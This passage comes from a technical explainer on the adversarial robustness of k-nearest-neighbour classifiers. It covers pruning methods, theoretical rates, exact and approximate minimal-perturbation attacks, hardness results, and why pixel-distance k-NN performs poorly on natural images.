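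For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, so the formula gives a k of about 41,000. A vote among 41,000 of the 50,000 training images, only 5,000 of which belong to each class, would give very little information about the image being classified. The full condition also multiplies the formula by an unspecified constant and divides it by a margin smaller than one half, which makes k even larger unless the constant is small. Without the constant and the margin, k would fall to 1% of the training set only at about 620 million images. For 2,000 points in the plane, the same formula gives a k of about 174, which is usable.

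The condition is sufficient, but Wang and colleagues left open whether it is necessary. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, found that a much smaller k is enough for a somewhat different goal. They give each input a robustness region that depends on its distance from places where the other label is more likely, rather than requiring the same radius everywhere. Their target classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever inputs occur, and elsewhere it uses the Bayes label of the closest place where inputs occur. No classifier of the same accuracy can have strictly larger robust regions around every input.

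k-NN approaches this target if k/n tends to zero and k grows faster than log n. Growth in proportion to log n is not enough in general. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the probability of label 1 at x is x itself. Near 0.5 the labels are almost coin flips. With k proportional to log n, the chance of a wrong majority falls only as a small power of 1/n, but the number of separate groups of k neighbours grows almost as fast as n, so some groups still vote wrongly. If k grows faster than log n, the chance of a wrong vote at any fixed distance from 0.5 falls faster than every power of 1/n, and the errors there die out.

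The natural logarithm of 50,000 is only about 11, but the result concerns growth and doesn't specify a k for a dataset of that size. The guarantee is also weak near where the more likely label changes. In the example above, the region for an input at 0.6 extends only 0.05 towards 0.5. The experiments in the 2021 paper used a related method, kernel classifiers, in which all examples vote and closer ones count for more. With 20% label noise on artificial data, a kernel that met the theory's conditions approached the best possible robust accuracy of 80%. A kernel that violated them had good clean accuracy but poor robustness.

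### Removing conflicting examples

Because a suitable k may be too large to use, Wang and colleagues proposed another approach, which is to remove training examples until opposite labels are far apart, and then run 1-NN on the rest. Their algorithm for two classes works as follows:

1. Choose a separation distance a. For each training example, poll a fairly large number of its nearest neighbours. If one label has a clear enough majority, take it as the confident label at that point. Otherwise, record no label.
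2. Trust an example if its own label matches its confident label, and if every training example within a of it has the same confident label.
3. Keep all the trusted examples. Add as many of the others as possible, provided that no two examples with opposite labels end up within a of each other.
4. Classify new inputs with 1-NN on the examples that remain.

The large vote is only for choosing the training examples, and each new input still needs just one neighbour. In the experiments the authors required a majority of more than 95%. With 2,000 examples, their formula then gives a vote of about 157 neighbours.

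If a trusted example of the correct class lies within τ of an input, every remaining example of the other class is more than *a* − τ away. The margin is therefore greater than *a* − 2τ, and the half-margin certificate covers perturbations up to *a*/2 − τ. Wang and colleagues state the robustness radius as *a* − 2τ, which is twice as large. This can't be right in general, because if the distance between two clusters with opposite labels is just over *a*, the 1-NN boundary runs halfway between them, only about *a*/2 from each.

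They tested the algorithm on three two-class problems:

- Halfmoon is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, with 2,000 training points.
- MNIST 1 versus 7 had 1,000 training images of each digit.
- Abalone asks whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years, given seven physical measurements, and had 500 training examples.

The experiments compared the pruned classifier with ordinary 1-NN and with two versions of 1-NN that had attacked copies of the training examples added to the training set. The attackers knew the classifier and its data. One attack moved the input straight towards the nearest example with a different label, and the other targeted a smooth approximation of 1-NN. On Halfmoon and Abalone, the pruned classifier was the most accurate at every attack size. On the two digits, it was slightly less accurate than the others under small attacks and more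 accurate under large ones. Neither attack is exact, so accuracy under the strongest attack of each size could be lower.

Pruning probably reduced accuracy on clean digit images. A kernel classifier trained to imitate pruned 1-NN labelled 95.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 98.9% for one trained to imitate ordinary 1-NN. The first agreed with pruned 1-NN on 97.6% of test images, and the second agreed with ordinary 1-NN on 99.3%.

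### Pruning and the r-optimal classifier

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) dropped the confidence vote. Its method, adversarial pruning, keeps the largest possible set of training examples in which any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. The method draws a graph with a point for each example and a line between every two examples that have different labels and are less than 2r apart, then deletes the fewest points needed to remove every line. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this exactly and quickly. With three or more, the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

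In the graph-paper example from the first section, with r = 0.6, the isolated blue example at (2, 2) conflicts with two red ones because each is 1 unit away, which is less than 2r. Deleting the blue example removes both conflicts, whereas keeping it would require deleting both red ones. After the deletion, 1-NN labels the point (1.8, 1.8) red instead of blue, and the robustness radius at that point rises from 0.3 to about 1.27.

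Yang and colleagues measured the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the label of a correctly classified test input. On nine two-class datasets, pruning with r = 0.3 multiplied this distance for 1-NN by between 1.19 and 4.69 under an exact attack. For the digits 1 and 7, the factor was 1.39. Pruning did at least as well as the algorithm of Wang and colleagues on all nine datasets, while adding attacked examples to the training set reduced the distance on eight. Because these figures cover only correctly classified inputs, they don't reflect any loss of accuracy. For image data, Yang and colleagues first reduced each image to 25 numbers, then perturbed those numbers instead of the pixels.

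The two pruning methods also have different goals. Wang and colleagues aim to be robust where the Bayes classifier is robust, but the Bayes classifier itself can be fragile. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) give an example in which the more likely label alternates so rapidly that both labels occur within r of every input. The Bayes classifier then has the highest possible clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of zero, while a constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 50%.

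Yang and colleagues aim instead for the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r. To construct it, one would choose a region for each class, at least 2r from the others, so that the regions contain as many correctly labelled inputs as possible, and then expand each region by r on every side. Inputs outside the original regions count as losses, because no classifier can be robust on all of them without losing robustness on more inputs elsewhere. Adversarial pruning solves the same problem with the training examples in place of the unknown distribution.

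Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by k-NN approaches the best possible robust accuracy for any two-class distribution as the training set size n grows, provided k/n tends to zero, which allows k = 1. This accuracy is measured at a radius slightly below r. In their experiments on Halfmoon with ℓ∞ attacks, the robust accuracy of 1-NN without noise approached 100% at an attack radius of 0.1 as the training set grew. With noise and pruning, it levelled off at about 80% at a radius of 0.09. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to estimate how many examples a problem with thousands of dimensions would need.

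### Why robustness calls for more smoothing

Zhang and colleagues work out such rates for two classes and ℓ2 attacks. They measure a classifier's error by how far it exceeds the error of the Bayes classifier on unperturbed inputs. Let E(r) be this excess under attacks of length up to r, so that E(0) is the ordinary excess error. Let B(r) be the probability that an input lies so close to the decision boundary that both labels occur within r of it. Then, for every classifier,

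½ [E(0) + B(r)] ≤ E(r) ≤ E(0) + B(r).

Unlike the exact split of robust error in the first section, B(r) also counts inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. It therefore depends only on where the inputs and the boundary lie, not on the labels, which makes it easier to analyse. For 1-NN with 10% label noise, E(0) tends to 0.08, while B(r) tends to 1 because cells with the wrong label appear next to every input. The robust error tends to 100%, almost entirely because inputs lie close to the boundary, so E(r) tends to 0.9, between the limits of 0.54 and 1.08.

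A classifier can reduce B(r) by averaging labels over wider areas, which removes small islands from its decision regions. Suppose the likelier label changes inside an island of width h. If label probabilities change at a limited rate, the new label can be likelier there only by an amount of order h. Ignoring the island therefore adds about h times its width, or h², to the error under attack. Keeping it adds about r, because an attacker can flip inputs near its edges. With r = 0.01 and constants set aside, ignoring an island of width 0.05 adds 0.0025 and keeping it adds 0.01, so a robust classifier should ignore it. Ignoring an island of width 0.2 would add 0.04, so that island is worth keeping.

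The two costs are equal at h = √r, which is 0.1 in this example, ten times the attack radius. More generally, if β measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary (β = 1 in the example), the width over which the classifier should average is of the order of the larger of

n^(−1/(2β + d)) and r^(1/(β + 1)).

The smoothing width usually used for accuracy shrinks as data accumulate. The width needed for robustness doesn't, so with enough data robustness always requires more smoothing than accuracy does. Fixed-k classifiers instead smooth over less and less of the space, because the area that their k neighbours cover keeps shrinking.

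The best achievable excess error also has two parts. Let α measure how rare inputs with nearly even label probabilities are, with larger values meaning rarer. When αβ < 1, the excess is of order

n^(−β(1 + α)/(2β + d)) + r^(β(1 + α)/(β + 1)).

More data reduces only the first part. In the worst case, the second part remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. If the label probabilities vary more smoothly in some directions than in others, the first part depends on a kind of average smoothness across directions, and the second depends on the smoothness in the roughest direction.

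Here accuracy and robustness can conflict. With one-dimensional inputs, β = 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2), the best robust excess shrinks like n^(−3/8), but a classifier that must also achieve the best rate for ordinary accuracy can do no better than n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, the two differ by a factor of only about 1.8 at a million examples. Yang and colleagues found no such conflict on image collections because the classes there were separated, whereas in this theory the label probabilities can pass gradually through one half.

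The theory offers little guidance for raw images. It assumes that inputs fill the unit cube, and with d = 3,072 the first part, n^(−β(1 + α)/(2β + d)), hardly falls as n grows. With β = 1, α = ½ and 50,000 examples, it is still about 0.995.

In low dimensions, where the theory applies, pruned nearest neighbours did worse than adversarially trained networks in a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues classified 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from three measurements, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, under attacks of up to 0.08. Averaged over the attack sizes, the test error was 8.92% for k-NN with adversarial pruning and 9.61% for the 1-NN algorithm of Wang and colleagues. Networks trained with projected gradient descent and with TRADES had errors of 6.79% and 7.01%. Zhang and colleagues' own classifier, which fits polynomials within cells, with cell sizes chosen by robust error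 on held-out data, had the lowest error, 6.35%.

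## How is the smallest damaging perturbation found?

An input's robustness radius is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label, so any perturbation that changes the label puts an upper limit on the radius. A search that finds none proves much less, because it may have missed one. For 1-NN with ℓ2 distance, an exact method takes a second or two per MNIST image. For larger k, researchers mostly use searches that can miss the smallest perturbation, and better searches have repeatedly lowered earlier estimates of how robust k-NN is.

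### Missing gradients

The usual attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. k-NN has no useful gradient because its prediction is constant within each region of the input space and changes only at the boundaries, so a tiny step almost never alters it. Projected gradient descent applied directly to k-NN would leave every image unchanged, so the measured robust accuracy would equal the clean accuracy, however fragile the classifier was.

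One way around this is to attack a smooth stand-in, such as a kernel classifier, and then try the perturbed image on k-NN itself. Yang and colleagues, who proposed adversarial pruning, compared such an attack with an exact search on 1-NN. For the digits 1 and 7, the stand-in attack's successful perturbations had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.262, while the smallest that worked averaged 0.070. For two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, the averages were 0.187 for the stand-in attack and 0.029 for the exact search. A tester using only the stand-in attack would have overestimated the robustness of 1-NN about fourfold on the digits and sixfold on the clothing images.

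(The same problem affects k-NN applied to the features of a neural network, where Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, strengthened standard attacks by training a small network to imitate the neighbours' votes.)

### Moving straight towards a wrong example

An attacker who knows the training data can avoid using gradients by moving the input straight towards a training example from another class until the prediction changes. This always works against 1-NN, but the resulting perturbation can be much larger than necessary.

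In a 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues refuted an earlier claim that the smallest perturbation must lie on a line from the input to some wrong example. They used geometry like this example's. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the nearest correct example at (10, −0.9) and the nearest wrong one at (10, 1). The boundary between their cells is the horizontal line at height 0.05, so moving the input straight up by just over 0.05 changes the label. An attacker who moves it directly towards the wrong example has to go about 0.5, ten times as far, because that path rises only 1 unit for every 10 units across. If both examples were 100 units to the right instead of 10, the factor would be about 100.

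Aiming for the nearest wall doesn't always work either. In the graph-paper example from the first section, a red input at (1.1, 1.2) is 0.3 below the nearest wall of the blue example at (2, 2), the line at height 1.5. Moving straight up to that line leads to (1.1, 1.5), which is still much closer to the red examples at (1, 1) and (1, 2) than to the blue one. To reach the blue cell, the attacker must get past all of its walls with red examples. The closest point that does so is the corner at (1.5, 1.5), which is 0.4 to the right and 0.3 up, so the distance to the boundary is 0.5. Moving straight towards (2, 2) would cross the boundary after about 0.535.

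### The exact computation for 1-NN

In general, the size of the smallest damaging perturbation is the distance from the input to the nearest Voronoi cell with a wrong label. Computing the whole Voronoi diagram is infeasible for images, because with n examples of d values each, the time grows roughly as n to the power d/2. For MNIST, where d = 784, that power is 392.

Wang and colleagues avoid the diagram by solving a separate problem for each wrong example. For an input x and a wrong example xj, they look for the shortest perturbation δ that makes xj at least as close as every correct example xi:

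minimise ½‖δ‖²

subject to δ·(xj − xi) ≥ ci for every correct example xi,

where ci = (‖x − xj‖² − ‖x − xi‖²)/2.

Each constraint puts the perturbed input on xj's side of one flat wall, and is linear in δ because the squared terms cancel. The result is a convex quadratic program, in which every local minimum is global and which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Solving it for every wrong example and taking the shortest δ gives the exact answer. The program doesn't need constraints that compare xj with other wrong examples, because the label is still wrong if one of those is closer.

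Khoury and Hadfield-Menell described the same attack in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019). If the attacker's budget is measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ1 but the classifier still finds neighbours by ℓ2 distance, the walls stay flat and each problem becomes a linear program, also solvable in polynomial time. The program above doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so an attacker who needs a valid image may need a somewhat larger perturbation than the program finds.

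### Skipping almost all the cells

For an MNIST image, about 54,000 training examples belong to other classes, and each requires solving a program with about 6,000 constraints. A commercial solver took 20 seconds for one program of that size, so solving all of them would take more than 12 days per image. Wang and colleagues needed about 178 seconds for 100 images.

The speed comes from lower bounds. Give each correct example a weight λi of zero or more, and let v be the sum of all the λi(xj − xi). Then every δ that satisfies the constraints also satisfies

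½‖δ‖² ≥ Σ λi ci − ½‖v‖².

Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results gives δ·v ≥ Σ λi ci. The bound follows because δ·v can never exceed ½‖δ‖² + ½‖v‖². The dual problem is to choose the weights that make the bound's right-hand side as large as possible, and the best weights make the two sides equal. In the graph-paper example, the best weights are 0.4 for the red example at (1, 2), 0.3 for the one at (2, 1) and 0 for the one at (1, 1). The right-hand side is then 0.125, which is half of 0.5 squared.

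Any other weights still give a valid bound. If only one weight is positive, the best bound is the distance to one wall, so the certificate from the second section is a quick, rough solution to the dual problem. For the input at (1.1, 1.2), the certificate gives 0.495 instead of 0.5.

The algorithm takes the wrong examples in order of their distance from the input. Solving the first program gives it a perturbation that works. It can then skip any later wrong example that has a wall farther away than the shortest perturbation found so far, because any perturbation that reached that example's cell would be longer. On MNIST, the algorithm had to solve an average of only 2.53 of the 54,000 programs, and checking each wrong example's walls with just eight correct examples was enough to rule out most of the others.

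The remaining programs are also easy to solve for their size, because most of their weights are zero. In a sample of 100 programs, only about 50 of some 7,600 weights were above zero on average. The solver starts with all weights at zero and changes one at a time, always choosing the one expected to give the largest gain. On a tenth of the MNIST training set, it was more than 60 times as fast as three standard solvers.

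The table gives the average ℓ2 length that each method found for 100 correctly classified test images, with the total running time on MNIST.

| Method | Type of result | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to walls | Lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
| All programs, with skipping | Exact | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
| Ten nearest wrong examples | Attack | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 |
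| Nearest wrong example only | Attack | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 |
| Smooth stand-in | Attack | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |
| Straight line, best of ten | Attack | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 |
| Straight line, one example | Attack | 1.851 | 1.446 | 145 |
| Towards the average of a wrong class | Attack | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 |

The attack towards a class average would make 1-NN look about three times as robust as it is on MNIST. The attack along a single straight line overestimates robustness by 24%. Solving only the optimisation program for the nearest example from another class overestimates it by less than 3% and takes less than a third as long as the straight-line attack.

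### Higher-order cells

For k above 1, the predicted label depends on which k examples are nearest. An order-k Voronoi cell is the region of points that share the same k nearest neighbours. The label is constant within each cell, so the attacker again needs the closest cell with a wrong label. Each cell is still convex with flat walls, because it is defined by k(n − k) linear constraints, which require each of the k neighbours to be closer to the point than each of the n − k other examples.

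The number of cells makes this difficult. Any set of k examples might have one, so there can be up to "n choose k" cells, the number of ways to pick k examples out of n. For 2,000 examples this is about 1.3 billion with k = 3 and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ with k = 5. Many of these sets have no cell. In the graph-paper example, no point can have (1, 1) and (4, 4) among its three nearest neighbours without also having (2, 2), which lies on the line between them. But finding out which sets have no cell requires some computation for each set.

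Yang and colleagues prove that if the cells are convex with flat walls, searching all of them finds the smallest perturbation, whether attackers and classifier measure distance in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Their practical version takes the 50 training examples nearest to the input that have a different label, finds the cell containing each one, and solves only the programs for those cells. On each of nine two-class datasets, its average ℓ∞ perturbation for 3-NN was smaller than those of three earlier attacks. For the digits 1 and 7 it was 0.097, compared with 0.221 for the best earlier attack. The improvement was below 10% on two artificial-looking, low-dimensional datasets.

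This shortcut works well for k = 1, where every cell contains a training example, but most cells contain none when k is larger. For 3-NN with 1,000 training examples in each of two classes, the method could search at most 1,000 of the 1.3 billion possible cells, even without the limit of 50.

### Faster searches for larger k

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, gave up on enumerating cells and went back to gradients. They pick a few guide examples, half from a nearby wrong class and half from the correct class, and minimise

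Σ max{wi(‖gi − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖².

Here gi is a guide example, and wi is 1 if its class is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The threshold η is the distance from the perturbed input to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is how close an example must be to get a vote. A wrong guide adds to the sum until it comes inside the threshold, and a correct guide adds to it until it is pushed outside. Δ is a tiny gap that prevents ties. The last term keeps the perturbation short, and the attack tries different values of c to find the best balance. Unlike the vote, this sum changes smoothly as the input moves, so gradient descent works.

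An earlier attack by the same two researchers fixed the guides and the threshold at the start, although both go out of date as the input moves. The new attack updates them every 20 steps. It also starts from several places, including nearby examples of wrong classes, which makes it less likely to get stuck. The next table shows the average ℓ2 perturbation and approximate running time on the task of telling the digits 3 and 5 apart, using 2,000 full-size training images.

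| k | Exact search | Yang and colleagues, 50 cells | Earlier gradient attack | New gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 (30 hours) | 2.475 (2 hours) | 3.434 (1 minute) | 2.748 (5 minutes) |
| 3 | too slow | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 2.967 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | too slow | 3.247 (44 hours) | 3.976 (1 minute) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

For k = 3 and k = 5, the new attack lowered the earlier gradient-based estimates by 24% and 22%. It also slightly beat the 50-cell search in less than 1% of the time. For k = 1, where the truth is known, it still overshot by 11%, so the real values for k = 3 and k = 5 are probably lower too. (The 30 hours reflect a general-purpose solver without the skipping rules, so they say little about how fast an exact 1-NN search can be.)

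Differences of this size can change which classifier looks more robust. On the full MNIST problem with k = 5, the earlier attack needed an average perturbation of 3.32 against plain k-NN, which made k-NN look more robust than an adversarially trained network, at 2.83. The new attack needed only 2.19, which makes k-NN look less robust than the network.

Sitawarin, Wagner and colleagues returned to searching cells in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020). Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, searches outwards from the input. It lists the walls of the input's order-k cell by distance, crosses the nearest one, adds the walls of the new cell to the list, and repeats until it enters a cell with a wrong label. Crossing a wall replaces one of the k neighbours with a new one. A theorem limits the possible replacements to points whose ordinary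 Voronoi cells touch the cell of at least one of the current k neighbours.

If GeoAdEx considers every wall and has unlimited time, the first wrong cell it enters gives the smallest perturbation. If it stops early, the distance to the last wall it crossed is a certified lower bound on the smallest perturbation, because it has already searched everything closer. In practice, it checks only 20 candidate neighbours for each cell and stops after 100 seconds per input. It can therefore miss a wall and a nearby wrong cell behind it, so neither guarantee holds. On a variety of datasets, it still found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks did.

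The extra search makes GeoAdEx slower. With k = 3 on a dataset of 490 training examples with 14 values each, it took 3,351 seconds in total, compared with 654 for Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack and 8 for the 50-cell search. Running a quick attack first saves time, because GeoAdEx can then ignore every wall farther away than the perturbation already found. On another dataset, leaving out the quick attack increased the running time from 561 to 1,163 seconds.

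### How hard is the problem?

Researchers who try to explain classifiers' decisions study the same mathematical problem, which is to find the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an efficient algorithm can solve it exactly for k-NN.

With ℓ2 distance and any fixed k, an algorithm can find the smallest damaging perturbation in polynomial time, but its running time raises the number of examples to a power that depends on k. Under a widely believed assumption, no algorithm can avoid this. If k can grow with the data, the problem is NP-hard, as is optimal pruning with three or more classes.

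The proof turns the search for a clique, a set of k points in a graph that are all joined to one another, into an attack on a classifier. Each point of the graph becomes a training example at distance α from the input. Two such examples are α apart if a line joins their points, and slightly farther apart if not. Another k examples, all of the opposite class, sit at or extremely near the input, and the classifier uses 2k − 1 neighbours. To change the label, an attacker must get at least as close to k of the graph's examples as to those at the input. The shortest way to do this has length

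α√(k / (2(k + 1)))

if some k examples form a clique, and is slightly longer if none do. Anyone who could compute the exact length quickly could therefore find out quickly whether a graph has a clique. Since the two lengths are so close, the proof doesn't rule out fast methods that come near the true minimum, which is all that most robustness tests need.

With ℓ1 distance, the problem is NP-hard even for 1-NN with just two training examples. The boundary between the two examples is no longer flat, and choosing which input values to change becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which involves picking items worth enough in total without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is also NP-hard for binary inputs when distance is the number of positions that differ, though the proof is different. Even so, Barceló and colleagues found that modern solvers solved NP-hard cases of 1-NN with hundreds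 of input values and thousands of training examples in under two minutes. In one case, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white image of a 4 made 1-NN label it a 9.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that approximate answers can also be hard to compute for several kinds of classifier. Their k-NN result covers binary inputs and an objective that adds a penalty for the size of the change, so it doesn't apply to finding the shortest ℓ2 perturbation.

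*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) also extends certificates to distances learned from data, using an upper bound, κ, on the Lipschitz constant of the learned distance. No perturbation shorter than the margin divided by 2κ can change a 1-NN prediction. With ordinary ℓ2 distance, κ is 1, which gives the half-margin certificate.

The paper's condition for k-NN is stricter than necessary because it requires the whole set of neighbours to stay the same, and most changes in that set don't change the majority. The set stays the same for perturbations shorter than 1/(2κ) times the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th distances. For 3-NN at the graph-paper point (1.8, 1.8), this certifies perturbations only up to about 0.15, while the vote-counting certificate in the second section gave 1.14.

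### What to ask of a reported robust accuracy

Comparing robustness figures requires knowing whether each is an exact value, a certified lower limit or the share of inputs that survived an attack, which is only an upper limit. Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small neural network on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The exact robust accuracy of 1-NN was 72.94%. The network's accuracy under attack was 18.32%, and a leading verification method could not certify a single image, so its true robust accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 18.32%. Since even that upper limit is below 72.94%, 1-NN was more robust in this test. If the network's accuracy under attack had been 80%, it would not have shown that the network was better, because its true robust accuracy could still have been below 72.94%.

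Figures based on attacks depend on how the search was done. An attack designed for neural networks is almost useless for measuring the robustness of k-NN unless it has been adapted to handle the missing gradients. The result of a search through cells depends on how many cells it covers, and the result of a gradient attack depends on where it starts and how often it updates its guide points. An attack can be checked by running it with k = 1, where the exact minimum is available, and measuring how far its result exceeds that minimum.

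The average perturbation length doesn't give the robust accuracy at a particular budget, which depends on how many inputs have a radius below that budget. The average may also leave out inputs on which the attack failed. In the MNIST test with k = 5, Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack succeeded on only 97% of the images, while the new one succeeded on all of them and still had the smaller average.

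## Why do nearest neighbours misclassify so many natural images?

On raw pixels, 1-NN labels about 97% of handwritten digits correctly but only about a third of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its robust accuracy on those photographs therefore can't exceed about a third, however well it resists attacks. Photographs are harder because pixel distance depends more on background, lighting and position than on what a photograph shows, and because most new photographs have no close neighbour even among 50,000 stored images.

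### Accuracy on raw pixels

*An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (Setterqvist, Kruglyak and Forchheimer, 2022) reproduced the usual nearest-neighbour error rate on MNIST, 3.09%, with k = 1. A large k does worse. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) reported an error rate of 5.43% on unperturbed digits with k = 75, compared with 1.22% for a basic neural network. The best methods and people both misclassify only about 0.2% of the digits.

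The gap is far wider on CIFAR-10. Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *CIFAR-10*, tested several classifiers on the same images:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| k-NN on all 3,072 pixel values | 33.86% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of pixel values for each class) | 37.5% |
| Support vector machine (an older learning method) | 49.88% |
| Convolutional neural network | 93.33% |

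Guessing would score 10%, and the best networks now reach 99.5%. The k-NN accuracy of 72.65% that *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021) reports for ImageNet isn't comparable, because it uses features from a trained network in place of pixels. (The network itself reached 76.01%.)

The images' small size is not the main problem. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked people to sort colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. People still got more than 80% right at 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

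### What pixel distance responds to

Pixel distance compares each value only with the value at the same position in the other image. A thin handwritten 1, for example, might be a white vertical line on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, so the moved copy is √40, or about 6.3, from the original. An all-black image is closer to the original, at √20, or about 4.5.

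Shifting a photograph slightly can change its nearest neighbour. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) stored a 28-by-28 window from the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. They then moved the window down and to the right by one to four pixels and looked up the nearest stored image. In their examples, a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different photograph the nearest neighbour, though the picture looked almost the same. They add that such switches become more likely as the stored collection grows.

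The background can outweigh the object because it usually covers more of the image. Suppose a cat fills a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, or 768 of its 3,072 values, and the rest is grass. A second image with the same cat on snow, where every background value differs by 0.3, is at a distance of 0.3 × √2,304, or 14.4. A third image with a dog on the same grass, where the values in that quarter differ by 0.3, is at a distance of 0.3 × √768, or about 8.3, so 1-NN would match the cat on grass with the dog.

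Lighting and viewpoint cause similar trouble because a change in either can alter every pixel. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), shows a portrait with three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance. Li, Adeli and colleagues conclude that k-NN with pixel distance "is never used".

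Pixel distance poorly matches what is useful for classification, as measurements on CIFAR-10 show. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in pixel space along which a set of images varies most and ranks them. The first 16 of the 3,072 directions contain 72% of the variance. They also account for 72% of the average squared distance between two images, because that average is always twice the total variance. A network given only those 16 directions labelled just 43% of test images correctly, while a network given only the directions after the 512th, which contain 2% of the variance, reached 85%.

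k-NN doesn't benefit from the small directions in the way a network does. Abouelnaga and colleagues raised its accuracy from 33.86% to 41.78% by keeping only the first 30 directions. A network can learn which combinations of small differences matter, whereas a distance just adds up all the squares, so the useful differences probably disappear among the irrelevant ones.

### Distances in many dimensions

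The large number of pixel values also makes it harder to tell near images from far ones. If each image consists of d independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the typical distance between two images is about √(d/6), which grows with d, but the spread around it stays near 0.2. With d = 2 and 50,000 stored images, the nearest is typically about 0.002 away and the farthest more than 0.7, hundreds of times as far. With d = 3,072, the nearest is about 21.7 away and the farthest about 23.6, only 9% farther, so tiny random differences determine which image is nearest.

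The problem is less severe for real photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and the images vary in far fewer independent ways. Prach and Lampert estimated this number of ways, called the intrinsic dimension D, from how quickly nearest neighbours get closer as the dataset grows. As in the third section, the distance to the nearest neighbour among n images shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D). For CIFAR-10, they estimated that D is about 28. Distances between random points vary much more in 28 dimensions, where the farthest of 50,000 points from a given point is more than twice as far away as the nearest.

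But 28 dimensions are still far too many for 50,000 images to cover densely. Doubling the dataset brings the nearest neighbour only about 2.4% closer, and halving the distance requires about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images. Prach and Lampert calculate that a typical distance close to 1 would require at least 10³¹ images, which implies a typical distance of about 9 with 50,000.

A rough count by Efros (2017), given in a talk, suggests why MNIST is so much easier than natural images. He assumed about 1,000 variations of each of the ten digits, or 10,000 in all, and MNIST has 60,000 training images to cover them. For the natural world he assumed 100,000 kinds of object, each with 10,000 variations in pose, scale, lighting and so on, which makes a billion before counting combinations of objects.

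### Why separated classes don't guarantee accuracy

In these results, an image's nearest neighbour often belongs to the wrong class. This seems to conflict with the measurements of separation in the second section, where images of different classes were always well apart.

Separation means that no wrong-class image is very close to a new image, but the nearest wrong-class image can still be closer than the nearest right-class one. Suppose that a new photograph of a cat is 9.2 from the nearest stored cat and 8.9 from the nearest stored dog. No dog is close to the photograph, but 1-NN still labels it "dog".

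In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images of different classes are 2.83 apart in ℓ2. If that gap held for all possible images, any neighbour closer than 2.83 would have the correct label. But the typical nearest neighbour is 9 away, and at that distance the gap implies nothing about the label. By the scaling rule above, it would take around 2 × 10¹⁸ images to bring the typical nearest neighbour within 2.83. With fewer images, 1-NN depends on the right class tending to be closer, and that tendency has to be strong because there are nine wrong-class images stored for every right-class one.

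### How many examples would be enough?

Prach and Lampert prove that a certain number of examples is enough for 1-NN. Their Theorem 2 concerns inputs with d values between 0 and 1, and assumes that some classifier is perfectly accurate under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to δ. Given at least

n = 37 ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ

independent training examples, 1-NN with ℓ∞ distance then has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations up to δ/2. (The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.)

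The proof has three steps:

1. Because a robust classifier exists, inputs of different classes are at least 2δ apart.
2. If a training example lies within δ of a test input, 1-NN labels that input correctly under every perturbation shorter than δ/2. This follows from the same argument as the sampling condition in the third section.
3. Divide the space into ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ boxes with sides no longer than δ. A test input that shares a box with a training example has one within δ. If a box has probability p, the chance that a test input falls in it and that no training example does is at most p × e^(−np), which is never more than 1/(en). Adding this up over all the boxes gives at most 1/(37e), or just under 1%.

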